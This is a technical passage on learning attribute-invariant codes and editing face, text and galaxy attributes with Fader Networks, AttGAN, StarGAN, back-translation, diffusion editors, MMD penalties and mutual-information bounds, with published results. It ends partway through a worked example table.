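The decoder mirrors the encoder, with seven layers that each receive S and double the height and width. A binary attribute becomes the pair (1, 0) or (0, 1), and each number in the pair fills a constant map that is appended to the layer's other inputs. With a single attribute, the first decoder layer takes 514 maps as input and the last takes 18. Perarnau, van de Weijer and colleagues (2016), in *Invertible Conditional GANs for image editing*, had already found that it matters where the attribute labels enter the network. In their face editor, IcGAN, a classifier's predictions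 matched the requested attributes 89.8% of the time when the labels entered at the first layer of the image generator, but only 73.9% when they entered near the end.

The adversary has one convolutional layer with 512 filters, followed by two fully connected layers with 512 and n outputs. During training it uses *dropout*, which sets a random 30% of a layer's values to zero at each step. Lample and colleagues call dropout in the adversary "extremely beneficial". In a review published by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, a reviewer asked why dropout was important and what happened without it, but the paper gives no comparison. Adding dropout to the decoder made the results significantly worse.

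All information about the face has to pass through the code, which is the adversary's input. *Skip connections*, which feed early encoder layers directly into the decoder, would let information bypass the code. The paper does not mention them, but the published implementation supports them. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Space Factorisation and Manipulation via Matrix Subspace Projection*, blame them for an image where a woman has been turned into a man but her original eyebrows are still visible above the new ones.

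Some of the published code's default settings differ from the paper's, so they are worth checking before running it. The documentation, as reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, lists defaults of zero skip connections, six layers where the paper has seven, and a learning rate of 0.0002 where the paper has 0.002. With six layers, the latent code has 8,192 numbers, four times as many as in the paper.

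### Raising λ from zero

At training step t, the weight on the adversarial term is

λ(t) = 0.0001 · min(t/500,000, 1).

Training therefore starts with an ordinary autoencoder and gradually adds pressure for invariance. With 32 images per step, the increase in λ takes 16 million images, about 80 times the size of the collection. Lample and colleagues call this schedule critical because, without it, the adversary disturbed the encoder too much even at low values of λ. The final λ is not comparable to the much larger values, between 1 and 8, that Xie and colleagues used, because here λ balances a log-probability against a pixel error.

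If λ is too large, the code loses information about the face as well as about S. The pictures become blurry because, as in the pixel example, a decoder that lacks some detail minimises its squared error by drawing the average of the possibilities. If λ is too small, S remains in the code and changing the input has little effect. *Adversarial Learning of Disentangled and Generalizable Representations for Visual Attributes (2019)* criticises the method for this trade-off between invariance and reconstruction quality. Li and colleagues add that there is no principled way to choose such weights, so developers have to find them by trial and error.

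Lample and colleagues selected their models based on the output images. They measured the reconstruction error, and after each pass through the data they swapped the attributes of the validation images and counted how often a classifier detected the new values. Human judges then made the final choice from edited training images. None of these criteria measures how much information about S remains in the code.

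### From binary labels to a slider

During training, the decoder receives only (1, 0) or (0, 1). Replacing this pair with (1 − α, α) turns the attribute into a slider, where α = 0 means "no glasses" and α = 1 means "glasses". Because S enters as constant maps, it directly adds an offset b + αc to each filter's output, where b and c are learned weights. The decoder's output therefore changes smoothly with α.

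The training data do not determine what the picture should look like at α = 0.5. The decoder was trained only on the two end values, so the intermediate pictures depend on how the network happens to interpolate. Perarnau and colleagues chose not to train IcGAN on interpolated binary labels because such values never occur in the data. Yet when they moved gradually from one reconstructed face to another, changing code and labels together, the intermediate faces looked plausible. Smooth transitions are therefore possible, but α is not calibrated, so setting "young" to one half does not produce a person of average age.

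The decoder extrapolates when α is below 0 or above 1. The published code's documentation recommends going up to α = 2 for glasses and gender, and up to α = 10 for age and narrow eyes, because some changes are noticeable only at high values. At α = 10, the offset in each filter is ten times as far from its "no" value as it ever was in training. Needing such high values means that the decoder responds only weakly to age and narrow eyes within the range it was trained on. Possible reasons are that traces of age remain in the latent code and that narrowing the eyes changes few pixels.

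For a continuous attribute, the adversary could in theory predict a number and use a regression loss. Vitalab (2020), a research group that summarizes papers, notes that the method is known to perform poorly on such attributes in practice.

### The test on celebrity faces

Lample and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled for 40 attributes, and compared it with IcGAN. Perarnau and colleagues had built IcGAN in two stages. They first trained a generator, against a detector of fake images, to draw 64-by-64-pixel faces from 100 random numbers and 18 attribute labels. They then trained encoders to estimate the numbers and labels from which the generator would produce a given real photograph. Neither stage penalises information about S in the code.

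Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the images for accuracy and naturalness. To measure accuracy, ten workers looked at each of 100 images per model and attribute and said, for example, whether the person wore glasses. For swapped images, an answer counted as correct if it matched the new value. To measure naturalness, ten workers looked at each of 100 images per model and said whether it was a real photograph or a computer-generated fake. The table gives the percentages of correct answers and of "real" answers.

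| Images | Accuracy: mouth open or closed | Accuracy: smile | Accuracy: glasses | Naturalness: mouth | Naturalness: smile | Naturalness: glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 89.0 | 88.3 | 97.6 | 92.6 | 87.0 | 88.6 |
| IcGAN, reconstructed | 88.1 | 91.7 | 86.2 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 14.8 |
| IcGAN, swapped | 10.1 | 9.9 | 47.5 | 11.4 | 22.9 | 9.6 |
| Fader Network, reconstructed | 91.8 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 75.2 | 78.8 |
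| Fader Network, swapped | 66.2 | 97.1 | 76.6 | 79.0 | 31.4 | 45.3 |

On swapped images, an editor that changed nothing would score 100% minus its reconstruction accuracy. For IcGAN, that would be 11.9% for the mouth, where it scored 10.1%, and 8.3% for the smile, where it scored 9.9%. Its edits of these two attributes therefore had almost no visible effect. The Fader Network clearly changed the faces, though about a third of the judgements on mouths and a quarter of those on glasses did not match the new value.

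Workers correctly identified whether the person was smiling in 97.1% of judgements on images with swapped smiles, compared with 88.3% for real photographs, but they took only 31.4% of the swapped images for real. The decoder may have been exaggerating the expression. Changes to the mouth were harder to see but looked much more natural.

The size of the images limits the naturalness result. Workers saw every picture at 64 by 64 pixels so that the sharper Fader images would not have an unfair advantage over IcGAN, but this hid flaws that would have been visible at 256 by 256, the resolution of the pictures in the paper. The two models' tasks may also have differed in difficulty, since IcGAN handled 18 attributes at once, whereas the example models released with the Fader code each handle one. The paper shows simultaneous changes of gender, eyes and glasses, but gives no measurements for them.

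In a smaller experiment with about 9,000 flower photographs, Lample and colleagues labelled a flower "pink" if at least five of its ten captions contained the word. Raising the slider turned flowers pink, and lowering it turned pink flowers yellow or orange while the background stayed the same. "Not pink" does not specify a colour, so the decoder had to use one it had learned from the other flowers in the training set.

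### Good swaps and invariant codes

Lample and colleagues present the edited faces as confirmation that the code is invariant to the attributes. They report no test of the code with an attacker, and good edits cannot replace that test. Suppose one number in the code is +0.01 for faces with glasses and −0.01 for faces without. Because S already supplies this information, the decoder can give the number a weight of zero. Every swap would then work perfectly, yet an attacker could still tell from the number's sign who wears glasses. The adversary should discourage the encoder from leaving such a trace, but only to the extent that the adversary detects it.

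Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026), in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, make the general point that a decoder can turn some different codes into nearly identical images. The direct test is to train an attacker to predict the attribute from the finished codes. Gabbay and Hoshen (2019), in *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement*, did this for several other image models and found that codes meant to exclude a class label still contained information about it. Researchers have also recovered the attribute from a text model similar in design to a Fader Network.

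The part of Creswell and colleagues' encoder that predicts S was competitive with a leading face classifier, and they took this as a sign that the attribute had moved out of Z. This evidence is also indirect, because an encoder can predict S correctly and still keep a copy of it in Z. In their own results, the predictions were right 92% of the time with the adversary and 91% without it, even though editing mostly failed without it.

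The edits can still be good despite such a copy, so good edits do not show that the codes can be published without revealing S.

The evidence that editing preserves a person's identity is also indirect. Lample and colleagues acknowledge that they should have tested this, but they did not because they had noticed no problem and their reconstruction error was low, at 0.0009 compared with 0.028 for IcGAN. But reconstruction uses the true value of S, so its error does not measure what else changes when S is swapped. The 0.0009 may also be a mean squared error, although the paper calls it a root-mean-square error. On pixel values between −1 and 1, a root-mean-square error that low would be about a ninth of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, which is implausible for a code 96 times smaller than the picture.

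### What correlated attributes do to an edit

Even a perfectly trained Fader Network would sometimes have to change more than the chosen attribute. Suppose 60% of people with glasses are old, compared with 20% of people without. Suppose also that the code is independent of glasses and the decoder reconstructs every face exactly. The decoder must then draw old faces for 60% of the codes when S = 1 (glasses) and for 20% when S = 0. Because the codes have the same distribution in both groups, these percentages also apply if one decodes the same codes twice, once with each value of S. Changing only the glasses setting must therefore change the apparent age of at least 40% of the faces.

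Li and colleagues describe how developers face the same problem. If a network is trained only on labels for glasses, nothing in those labels separates the glasses from the older faces that often come with them. They cite results from Creswell and colleagues in which adding facial hair also changed the eyes and eyebrows. Smiling, which is less correlated with other features in the data, could be changed without altering them.

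Labelling the correlated attribute as well and giving it to the decoder separately removes this constraint, but the decoder then has to generate combinations that are rare or absent in the training data. Li and colleagues trained a Fader Network on all 40 CelebA attributes and used a classifier to check its edits. The network produced the requested combination in 42% of cases for men with beards, but in only 3% for women with beards and 2% for men with makeup. Changing the gender setting altered the measured presence of a beard by 0.28, and changing the smile altered the openness of the mouth by 0.20. Both figures were 0.01 for their own method, which separates the attributes by a matrix projection.

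This was a hard test, and the developers of a competing method ran it. They say that Fader Networks work best with one attribute and that the results were surprisingly poor compared with the published examples. The Fader images were also closer to real photographs than the competing method's, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of image quality (26.3 compared with 35.0, where lower is better).

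Li and Plummer (2022), in *Supervised Attribute Information Removal and Reconstruction for Image Manipulation*, show how correlations can also block an edit. In photographs of clothes, formal dresses tend to be long, so a code that keeps a dress's length still contains a clue to its formality. The decoder may use that clue instead of the requested value, which weakens the edit. If a correlated feature has been removed from the code, it changes along with S.

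### Using a Fader Network to test ideas about galaxies

Correlations matter even more when scientists treat an edited picture as evidence about causes. In *Exploring galaxy evolution with generative models*, Schawinski, Turp and Zhang (2018) used Fader Networks to study why isolated galaxies, called field galaxies, become redder when they join groups and clusters as satellites.

Schawinski and colleagues first trained a network on 26,706 galaxies, with S indicating whether a galaxy was a satellite. When they moved the slider for field galaxies, the pictures became redder and the central bulges more prominent. The galaxies might have looked redder because they were forming fewer stars, since young stars are blue, or because they contained more dust, which reddens light.

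They trained a separate network for each explanation, using 11,240 galaxies with high or low star formation relative to their mass and 1,452 with little or much dust. They also trained a linear classifier to distinguish 1,476 blue field galaxies from 1,476 red satellites. They then applied each edit to 148 blue field galaxies, choosing the slider value between 0 and 1 that brought the median classifier score closest to that of the real satellites. The chosen values were 0.64 for star formation and 1.00 for dust. The classifier did poorly at separating galaxies with reduced star formation from real satellites, whereas the dusty ones remained clearly different. Schawinski and colleagues concluded that a fall in star formation is the better explanation, in agreement with earlier observations and simulations.

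The network learned the difference between two groups of galaxies, which may differ in bulge size, mass and surroundings as well as star formation. By the same argument as for glasses and age, a network with an invariant code has to change correlated features along with star formation, so the edited pictures do not show what would happen to a galaxy if only its star formation fell. The selection rules for this sample did not refer to environment, so many of the galaxies with low star formation could have been satellites. In that case, the edited galaxies would resemble satellites partly because the network had learned from satellites.

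The test also put the dust explanation at a disadvantage. The dust network had about an eighth as much training data, and its slider stopped at the end of the permitted range, so the comparison could not show whether a stronger change would have matched. The star-formation slider stopped short of its limit, and choosing its value by the median score guaranteed part of the agreement. Schawinski and colleagues checked that each edit moved its own property in the right direction. They also warn that a poor match can result from inadequate data or an unsuitable network, that biases in the training data can look like physical effects, and that the approach can test a hypothesis but not prove it. They chose a question whose answer was already fairly well understood so that they could judge the method by whether it reached that answer.

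## Swapping attributes without an invariant code

An image-editing model can remove the glasses from a photograph even if its code still contains information about them, as long as the decoder relies on S instead. Fader Networks encourage the decoder to do so by removing that information from the code. The alternative is to leave the code as it is, decode it with a changed S during training, and penalise the networks when the resulting picture is wrong. No matched photographs are available for comparison, so the loss has to measure errors in other ways.

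### StarGAN and AttGAN

Two face editors released five days apart in November 2017 use similar losses to swap attributes. A classifier trained on real photographs checks whether the edited picture shows the requested attribute. A critic learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and the editor learns to make pictures that the critic classifies as real. A third loss keeps the rest of the picture the same.

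He, Zuo and colleagues (2017), in *AttGAN*, kept the encoder and decoder of a Fader Network but put no constraint on the code. Let s′ be a randomly chosen value of the attribute and X′ = D(E(X), s′) the edited picture. The encoder and decoder minimise the average of

100 · ‖X − D(E(X), S)‖₁ − 10 · log C(s′ | X′) − R(X′).

The first term is a reconstruction loss that sums absolute pixel differences. C(s′ | X′) is the classifier's probability for the requested value, and R(X′) is the critic's realism score. The weights bring the terms to a similar size. AttGAN also has skip connections around the code.

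The reconstruction loss uses the true S, so no term compares the edited picture with the original. He and colleagues suggest that the networks still preserve the details because editing is so similar to reconstruction that the ability learned for reconstruction transfers to it.

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *StarGAN*, made the comparison more direct. Their generator G takes a photograph and the requested value and returns the edited picture, with no separate code. The same network then converts the picture back, and a *cycle loss* measures the difference from the original:

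‖X − G(G(X, s′), S)‖₁.

This loss has a weight of 10, and the classifier's has a weight of 1. A single generator handles all the attributes, whereas methods that translate between two groups of images at a time need twelve networks to cover four groups. In a survey of 146 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, StarGAN received more votes than any of its three competitors for each attribute, with 66% for hair colour, 71% for age and 39% for gender. IcGAN, one of the competitors, received between 4% and 13%.

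He and colleagues tested what each of AttGAN's losses contributes by removing them one at a time. Without the classifier, the networks just reconstructed the photograph. Without the reconstruction loss, they produced the right attributes on what looked like a different person. Without the critic, the pictures stayed almost unedited apart from some noise, even though the classifier was still part of the training. The networks had probably learned to fool the classifier with the noise. A classifier applied to pictures can therefore fail in much the same way as an adversary applied to codes, and the critic helps to prevent this.

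### Does an invariant code lose too much?

He and colleagues call the demand for an invariant code "excessive". They argue that attributes such as age and gender are tied to other features of the face, so forcing the code to be independent of them also removes other information and leaves the pictures blurred or distorted.

In theory, this loss is avoidable. The one-bit code for glasses and smiles described earlier is independent of glasses, yet a decoder that also receives S can recover both features exactly. The argument is therefore about what happens in training, and the evidence is mainly example pictures. When He and colleagues trained a model with the losses of a Fader Network on many attributes at once, it could edit only glasses, gender and open mouths, and none of them well. When they added the invariance constraint to AttGAN, the attributes came out right but noses and mouths changed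 shape. A smaller weight on the constraint might have done less damage. In another comparison, Fader Networks trained separately for each attribute changed the requested attribute about as reliably as AttGAN but altered other attributes more often.

Correlated attributes provide a better argument against invariance. In the earlier example of glasses and age, an editor with a perfectly invariant code and perfect reconstruction has to make some faces look older or younger when it changes the glasses. An editor whose code may depend on S can preserve the age stored in the code and change only the glasses.

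But the correlation can return through the losses used to score the edited picture. CycleGAN, an earlier method for translating between two collections of images, has a separate critic for each collection. In a collection of people with moustaches, nearly everyone is a man, so the critic can classify a woman with a moustache as fake. In tests by He and colleagues, CycleGAN turned women into men when it added a moustache. AttGAN's critic compares edited pictures with real photographs of all kinds, and the women AttGAN edited remained recognisably female.

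### Edited pictures that still contain the original

A cycle loss can also preserve information that the edit should have removed. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps and another turned maps into photographs. In one example, the generated map showed a white roof with black dots as solid grey, but the photograph rebuilt from that map had every dot in the right place.

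The map contained the dots as a faint, rapidly varying pattern that people cannot see. Chu and colleagues confirmed this by altering the maps. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only three brightness levels out of 256 changed the rebuilt photographs almost as much as any amount of noise could, and saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect. Changing each value in a 256 by 256 colour image by at most one level can store 196,608 bits, or about 24 kilobytes, which is more than enough to hold such details.

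The training objective encourages this behaviour. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map does not contain enough information to recover the original photograph. The cycle loss rewards exact recovery and the critic requires the map to look real, and the network can satisfy both by hiding a signal in the map. Chu and colleagues compare the training to an adversarial attack in which the target, the second network, cooperates by learning to respond to ever smaller signals.

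StarGAN's cycle loss creates a similar incentive. Reconstructing the original glasses requires their shape and colour, but S records only that the person wore glasses. The edited picture could therefore still encode these details even when no glasses are visible. This hardly affects photo editing, but it is a serious problem for privacy because anyone with a suitable decoder could recover what the edit was supposed to hide.

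### Using edited pictures to make the code invariant

Judging the decoder's output can also produce an invariant code. *A Cyclically-Trained Adversarial Network for Invariant Representation Learning* (Chen, Konrad and Ishwar, 2019) trains an encoder and decoder without an adversary on the code. In its *forward cycle*, which resembles AttGAN, the decoder reconstructs the image with the true S and also generates a new image with a random value of S. It is trained to make a classifier accept the new image as a real one with that value. This encourages the encoder to leave S out of the code but doesn't ensure it, because S can remain in Z while the decoder learns to ignore it.

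The *backward cycle* addresses this. It takes an image X, generates a version X″ with a different attribute value, and encodes that version. If Z and Z″ are the two codes, the encoder and decoder minimise a weighted sum of

‖Z − Z″‖₁ and ‖X − D(Z″, S)‖².

The first term requires two versions of the same object to have the same code. Lample and colleagues wanted this property for Fader Networks but had no paired photographs to train on. This model generates its own pairs.

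Chen and colleagues then trained attackers on the finished codes. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Images | Attribute to remove | Random guessing | Forward cycle only | Both cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings of chairs | Style of chair | 0.07 | 3.21 | 0.79 |
| Faces in varied lighting (YaleFace) | Identity | 2.63 | 12.36 | 6.97 |
| Synthetic heads (UPNA) | Identity | 10 | 33.40 | 18.05 |

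The backward cycle roughly halved the attackers' accuracy on faces and reduced it by three quarters on chairs, with little or no loss of other information. On YaleFace, lighting could be predicted with 85% accuracy whether or not the cycle was used. The codes were still not invariant, since every attacker did clearly better than guessing.

In the same experiment, the edits depended little on invariance. A separate classifier, trained on real images, gave the requested identity an average probability of 0.99 on synthetic heads made with the forward cycle alone, and 1.00 with both cycles. The edits were almost perfect even when an attacker could identify the original person from the code a third of the time.

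Hidden signals could also undermine the backward cycle. If the generated image X″ contains a hidden signal of the original identity, the encoder can extract it and produce the same code for both images. The distance between the codes would then be zero, even though both would reveal S.

### Back-translation and the failure of the adversary on text

A year after *Fader Networks*, its first author, Lample, helped test whether such models really remove the attribute. In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) rewrote customer reviews to switch their sentiment between negative and positive while keeping the subject the same. They first trained a text model similar to a Fader Network, with an adversary that predicted the sentiment S from the code. They then fixed the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary. The table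 gives the accuracies of the adversary and the attacker for different weights λ on the adversarial loss.

| λ | Attacker, on test reviews | Adversary, during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | 89.45% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 85.04% |
| 0.01 | 91.3% | 75.47% |
| 0.03 | 93.5% | 61.16% |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 57.63% |
| 1 | 86.1% | 52.75% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 51.89% |

As λ rose from 0 to 0.1, the adversary's accuracy fell from 89% to 58%, but the attacker's rose slightly. The adversary's accuracy alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that most of the sentiment had gone. At λ = 10 the adversary was barely better than chance, while the attacker still recovered the sentiment 85.2% of the time, compared with 97.7% for a classifier that read the reviews themselves.

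The adversary probably failed because it had to learn from codes that changed at every step, whereas the attacker could train on fixed codes for as long as necessary. Lack of capacity was not the cause, since the adversary and the attacker had the same form.

A model of this kind could still change the sentiment. On full-length Yelp restaurant reviews, a separate classifier found the requested sentiment in 85.5% of the model's outputs. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that an invariant code was neither necessary for rewriting nor easy to obtain. They replaced the adversary with *back-translation*, a technique from machine translation.

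Suppose the original review X is "the soup was awful". The model encodes it, decodes it with S set to "positive", and might produce X′, "the soup was wonderful". Training then encodes X′, sets S back to "negative", and rewards the model for producing the original review. The code now comes from a positive text, but the correct output is negative. A decoder that took the sentiment from the code would get it wrong, so it has to "overwrite" that sentiment with the value of S. Back-translation thus supplies the mismatched codes and labels that ordinary reconstruction never provides. The full loss is

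−λ₁ log p(X | E(X̃), S) − λ₂ log p(X | E(X′), S),

where p is the probability that the decoder gives to the original review and X̃ is a copy of X with some words missing or out of order. The first term teaches the model to write fluently and keep the content. It also gives the decoder some reason to use S, because the missing words may be the ones that expressed the sentiment.

Back-translation resembles a cycle loss, but training does not send gradients back through the step that generates X′. Unlike CycleGAN, the model therefore gets no direct reward for hiding details of the original in X′.

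The encoder produces a vector for every word, which makes it easy for the decoder to copy the review word by word. Subramanian and colleagues therefore merged the vectors in groups of five, keeping the largest value in each dimension. Larger groups make it easier to change the sentiment but lose more of the original wording.

On the full-length Yelp reviews, the new model produced the requested sentiment 87.4% of the time, slightly more often than the Fader-like model. It also kept much more of the input text, scoring 54.5 on self-BLEU against the Fader-like model's 31.3. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the output shares with the input, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding an adversary to the new model lowered self-BLEU to 45.5 and did not improve accuracy. Separately, removing back-translation from the new model lowered self-BLEU to 32.8.

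The results were weaker for other attributes. When the model rewrote reviews to change the author's apparent gender, a classifier assigned the requested gender to 59% of them, while copying the reviews unchanged would have scored 50%. Subramanian and colleagues claimed only that rewriting does not require invariant codes, not that such codes are undesirable.

### Editing the code itself

Some editors need the attribute to be in the code. Wang, Hua and Wan (2019), in *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, trained an ordinary text autoencoder and a classifier C that predicts S from Z. The decoder receives no separate attribute. To change a review, they repeatedly adjust its code:

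Z ← Z − w · ∂[−log C(s′ | Z)]/∂Z,

where w is the step size. Each step makes the requested value s′ more probable according to the classifier, and the process stops when the classifier is sufficiently confident. The decoder then turns the new code into text. If Z were independent of S, the classifier would have nothing to learn and the gradient would give no useful direction. On Yelp reviews, the outputs had the requested sentiment 95.4% of the time, about the same as the best of eight earlier methods (95.2%), and were closer to rewrites by people.

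Many image editors now work in a similar way with *diffusion models*, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *LatRef-Diff* (Huang, Luo et al., 2026) describes an influential example, DiffAE. Its encoder produces a code Z describing the face, and running the diffusion steps in reverse produces a noise pattern that should contain the remaining details. A linear classifier trained on Z finds the direction that separates faces with glasses from faces without. To remove the glasses, the editor moves Z along this direction and decodes it with the same noise.

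Nothing guarantees that the two parts contain separate information. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a similar division, with pose, layout and texture in the noise, and calls it "empirical, not an orthogonality guarantee". The direction for one attribute can also include other attributes that often occur with it. According to Huang and colleagues, DiffAE shifted people's gaze when it added a smile.

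Their editor, LatRef-Diff, replaces the fixed direction with a *style code*, which can come from another photograph and specify, for example, a particular kind of glasses. With ordinary reconstruction, the network could reproduce the photograph without using the style code, just as a plain decoder can work without using S. During training they therefore approximately remove the glasses by moving the photograph's internal features along a suitable direction, and train the network to restore the glasses from the style code. Like back-translation, this creates an input whose attribute differs from that of the correct output. On average, a classifier found the requested smile, age or gender in 97.0% of the edited pictures, compared with 91.6% for DiffAE.

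Researchers still try to separate attributes from one another, usually without requiring them to be independent. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, which describes a representation with a few active features, so that moving the age slider is less likely to remove a person's glasses. Some fairness research still uses separate codes. *CAD-VAE* (2025) changes a face's gender by replacing only the part of the code assigned to gender.

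### What instruction-based editors change by mistake

The most widely used editors now take a request in words, such as "make the person's hair red". An invariant code does not suit this design, because users may ask to change anything, and a code independent of every property they might want to change would contain almost nothing. Fader Networks, by contrast, remove only a short list of attributes that the developer chose before training.

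These editors still make changes that nobody requested. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) gave six of them sequences of four requests about hair, accessories and head position, and evaluated about a million pictures from two collections of celebrity photographs, CelebA and CelebSET. A face recognition network measured how similar each result was to other photographs of the same person. The table shows how far this similarity fell relative to the unedited photograph, averaged over the four steps, and the number of unrequested changes per 100 requests.

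| Editor | Fall in similarity, CelebA | Fall in similarity, CelebSET | Unrequested changes, CelebA | Unrequested changes, CelebSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 30% | 22% | 14 | 19 |
| Flux Kontext Pro | 29% | 26% | 18 | 21 |
| Bagel-Edit | 30% | 31% | 16 | 21 |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | not tested | 28% | not tested | 18 |
| Qwen-Edit | 33% | 45% | 22 | 28 |
| Flux-Dev | 89% | 84% | 64 | 68 |

Many of the unrequested changes followed familiar correlations. Several editors made the hair brown when asked for a bob cut, or added a handlebar moustache when asked for sideburns. The editors made more such changes to men, especially dark-skinned men, and to older people. The counts are approximate. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, described each picture before and after the edit, and its descriptions agreed with those of human annotators only 80% of the time, so some apparent changes were probably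 errors in the descriptions.

Image editors can change skin colour even when the request has nothing to do with it. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) used three image editors to show people in various occupations and situations, for example as a chief executive or a wheelchair user. They produced 5,040 pictures from 84 portraits balanced by race, gender and age. Depending on the editor, 62% to 71% of the results had lighter skin than the original. The share was 72% to 75% for Black and Indian people and 44% for White people.

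Two AI models made these judgements. On a sample of 500 pictures, human raters saw much less lightening on average than the models did, although they also found significant differences between racial groups. Seo and colleagues analysed only one editor in detail. Adding a description of the person's skin, face and hair to the request reduced that editor's unwanted changes of apparent race, mostly for the groups it had changed most.

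An editor that follows requests more closely often preserves less of the person. In *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026), UltraEdit scored highest on agreement between request and picture, at 0.74, and had an identity similarity of 0.89. DragFlow, which prevents any change outside a chosen region, scored 0.98 on identity similarity but only 0.55 on agreement. *Flux-Sculptor* (2025) describes a similar pattern across 25 facial attributes. Its moderate edits were best at preserving the attributes that weren't meant to change, while editors that made stronger, sometimes exaggerated changes scored higher on the requested ones.

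Developers can miss this problem if they choose a model only by how realistic its pictures are and how often its edits succeed. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) examined editors for photographs of the retina, where an edited picture is useful only if it still shows the same patient's eye. When the editor SDEdit used the settings that gave the most successful edits, human readers more often thought its pictures showed a different eye than the same one. Weaker edits better preserved the eye's identity and signs of the patient's sex, with little loss of realism or editing success.

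## Bounds, statistical penalties and split codes instead of an adversary

An adversary is trained to estimate how much information about S remains in the code, and a poor estimate can give the encoder a misleading training signal. Several methods avoid training a classifier to predict S. Some compute the dependence between Z and S directly from a batch of codes. Others penalize keeping information about S in the code, or provide a separate code for it.

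### A noisy code and a penalty on group differences

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, built on the variational autoencoder, whose code is partly random. For each photograph, the encoder computes a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the code, then draws Z from the corresponding normal distributions. The encoder and decoder both receive S as an extra input. Without labels for Y, training maximises

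E[log p(X | Z, S)] − KL(q(Z | X, S) ‖ p(Z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, q is the distribution from which the encoder draws the code, and p(Z) is a standard normal distribution, the same for faces with and without glasses. Any detail that moves a photograph's code away from this distribution increases the KL term. Recording the glasses in Z therefore increases the KL term without improving reconstruction, because the decoder already receives S.

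This incentive alone is too weak to remove S from the code. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* tested it on handwritten digits, with the digit as S and the handwriting style as the content to keep. A classifier identified the digit from the code 97.1% of the time when neither the encoder nor the decoder received S, 84.1% when only the decoder did and 75.1% when both did, compared with 10% for guessing. Adding an adversary brought the accuracy close to guessing with little damage to the model's fit, but it severely degraded the generated images when the decoder did not receive S.

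Louizos and colleagues instead added a penalty called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares the codes of the two groups. Let z₁, z₂, … be the N₀ codes in a batch with S = 0, and z′₁, z′₂, … the N₁ codes with S = 1. The penalty is

MMD = (1/N₀²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/N₁²) Σ k(z′ᵢ, z′ⱼ) − (2/N₀N₁) Σ k(zᵢ, z′ⱼ),

where each sum runs over all pairs. The *kernel* k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²) measures similarity. It equals 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. The first two terms are the average similarities within each group, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between groups. If both groups have the same distribution, these averages are equal and the terms cancel. With this kernel and unlimited data, the MMD is zero only in that case.

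The MMD can detect differences that a simple adversary misses. In an earlier example, everyone without glasses had the code 0, while those with glasses were split evenly between −1 and +1, so a logistic regression could only guess. With γ = 1, the average similarity is 1 within the first group, 0.51 within the second and 0.37 between them. The MMD is therefore 1 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.77, which gives the encoder a clear signal. The prototype method of Zemel and colleagues matches only averages, and on census data Louizos and colleagues found that a random forest, a strong nonlinear classifier, could still detect the sensitive variable in its codes.

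If S and Y are related, removing S without using labels for Y can also make the code useless for predicting Y. Louizos and colleagues therefore trained a label predictor at the same time. Because S helps to predict Y, this training favors keeping S in the code, and the MMD penalty counteracts that effect.

They tested the full method on the photographs with five lighting directions that Xie and colleagues later used. A logistic regression identified the lighting from the codes with 57% accuracy, the same as with Xie and colleagues' adversary. Accuracy in identifying the person was 85%, slightly lower than with the adversary.

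### An upper bound on the information in the code

The MMD shows whether two distributions differ, but it does not measure the difference in bits. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, penalised the mutual information I(Z;S) through an upper bound. The derivation starts from two ways of splitting up what Z reveals about X and S together:

I(Z;X) + I(Z;S|X) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S).

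Here I(Z;X|S) is the information that Z gives about X to someone who already knows S. The encoder in this method computes Z from X and random noise, without seeing S. Once X is known, Z therefore reveals nothing more about S, so I(Z;S|X) = 0 and

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S).

The information about S is thus everything the code reveals about the photograph, minus what it would still reveal to someone who knew S. By definition, the last term is H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S). Substituting this gives

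I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − H(X|S) + H(X|Z,S).

H(X|Z,S) is the uncertainty about the photograph that remains when both the code and S are known. It is hard to compute, but a decoder that assigns the probability p(X|Z,S) to the photograph has an average loss at least this large. Therefore

I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X|S) + E[−log p(X | Z, S)].

The encoder cannot change H(X|S), so training needs to reduce only the other two terms: the total information in the code and the reconstruction loss of a decoder that receives S. The first term favours a smaller code. The second stops the encoder from discarding information that the decoder cannot get from S.

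For example, suppose a photograph (X) shows only whether a person wears glasses (S) and whether they smile. The two are independent, and each applies to half of all people. H(X|S) is then one bit, for the smile. The other quantities, also in bits, are as follows.

| Code and decoder | I(Z;X) | Decoder's loss | Upper bound | True I(Z;S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
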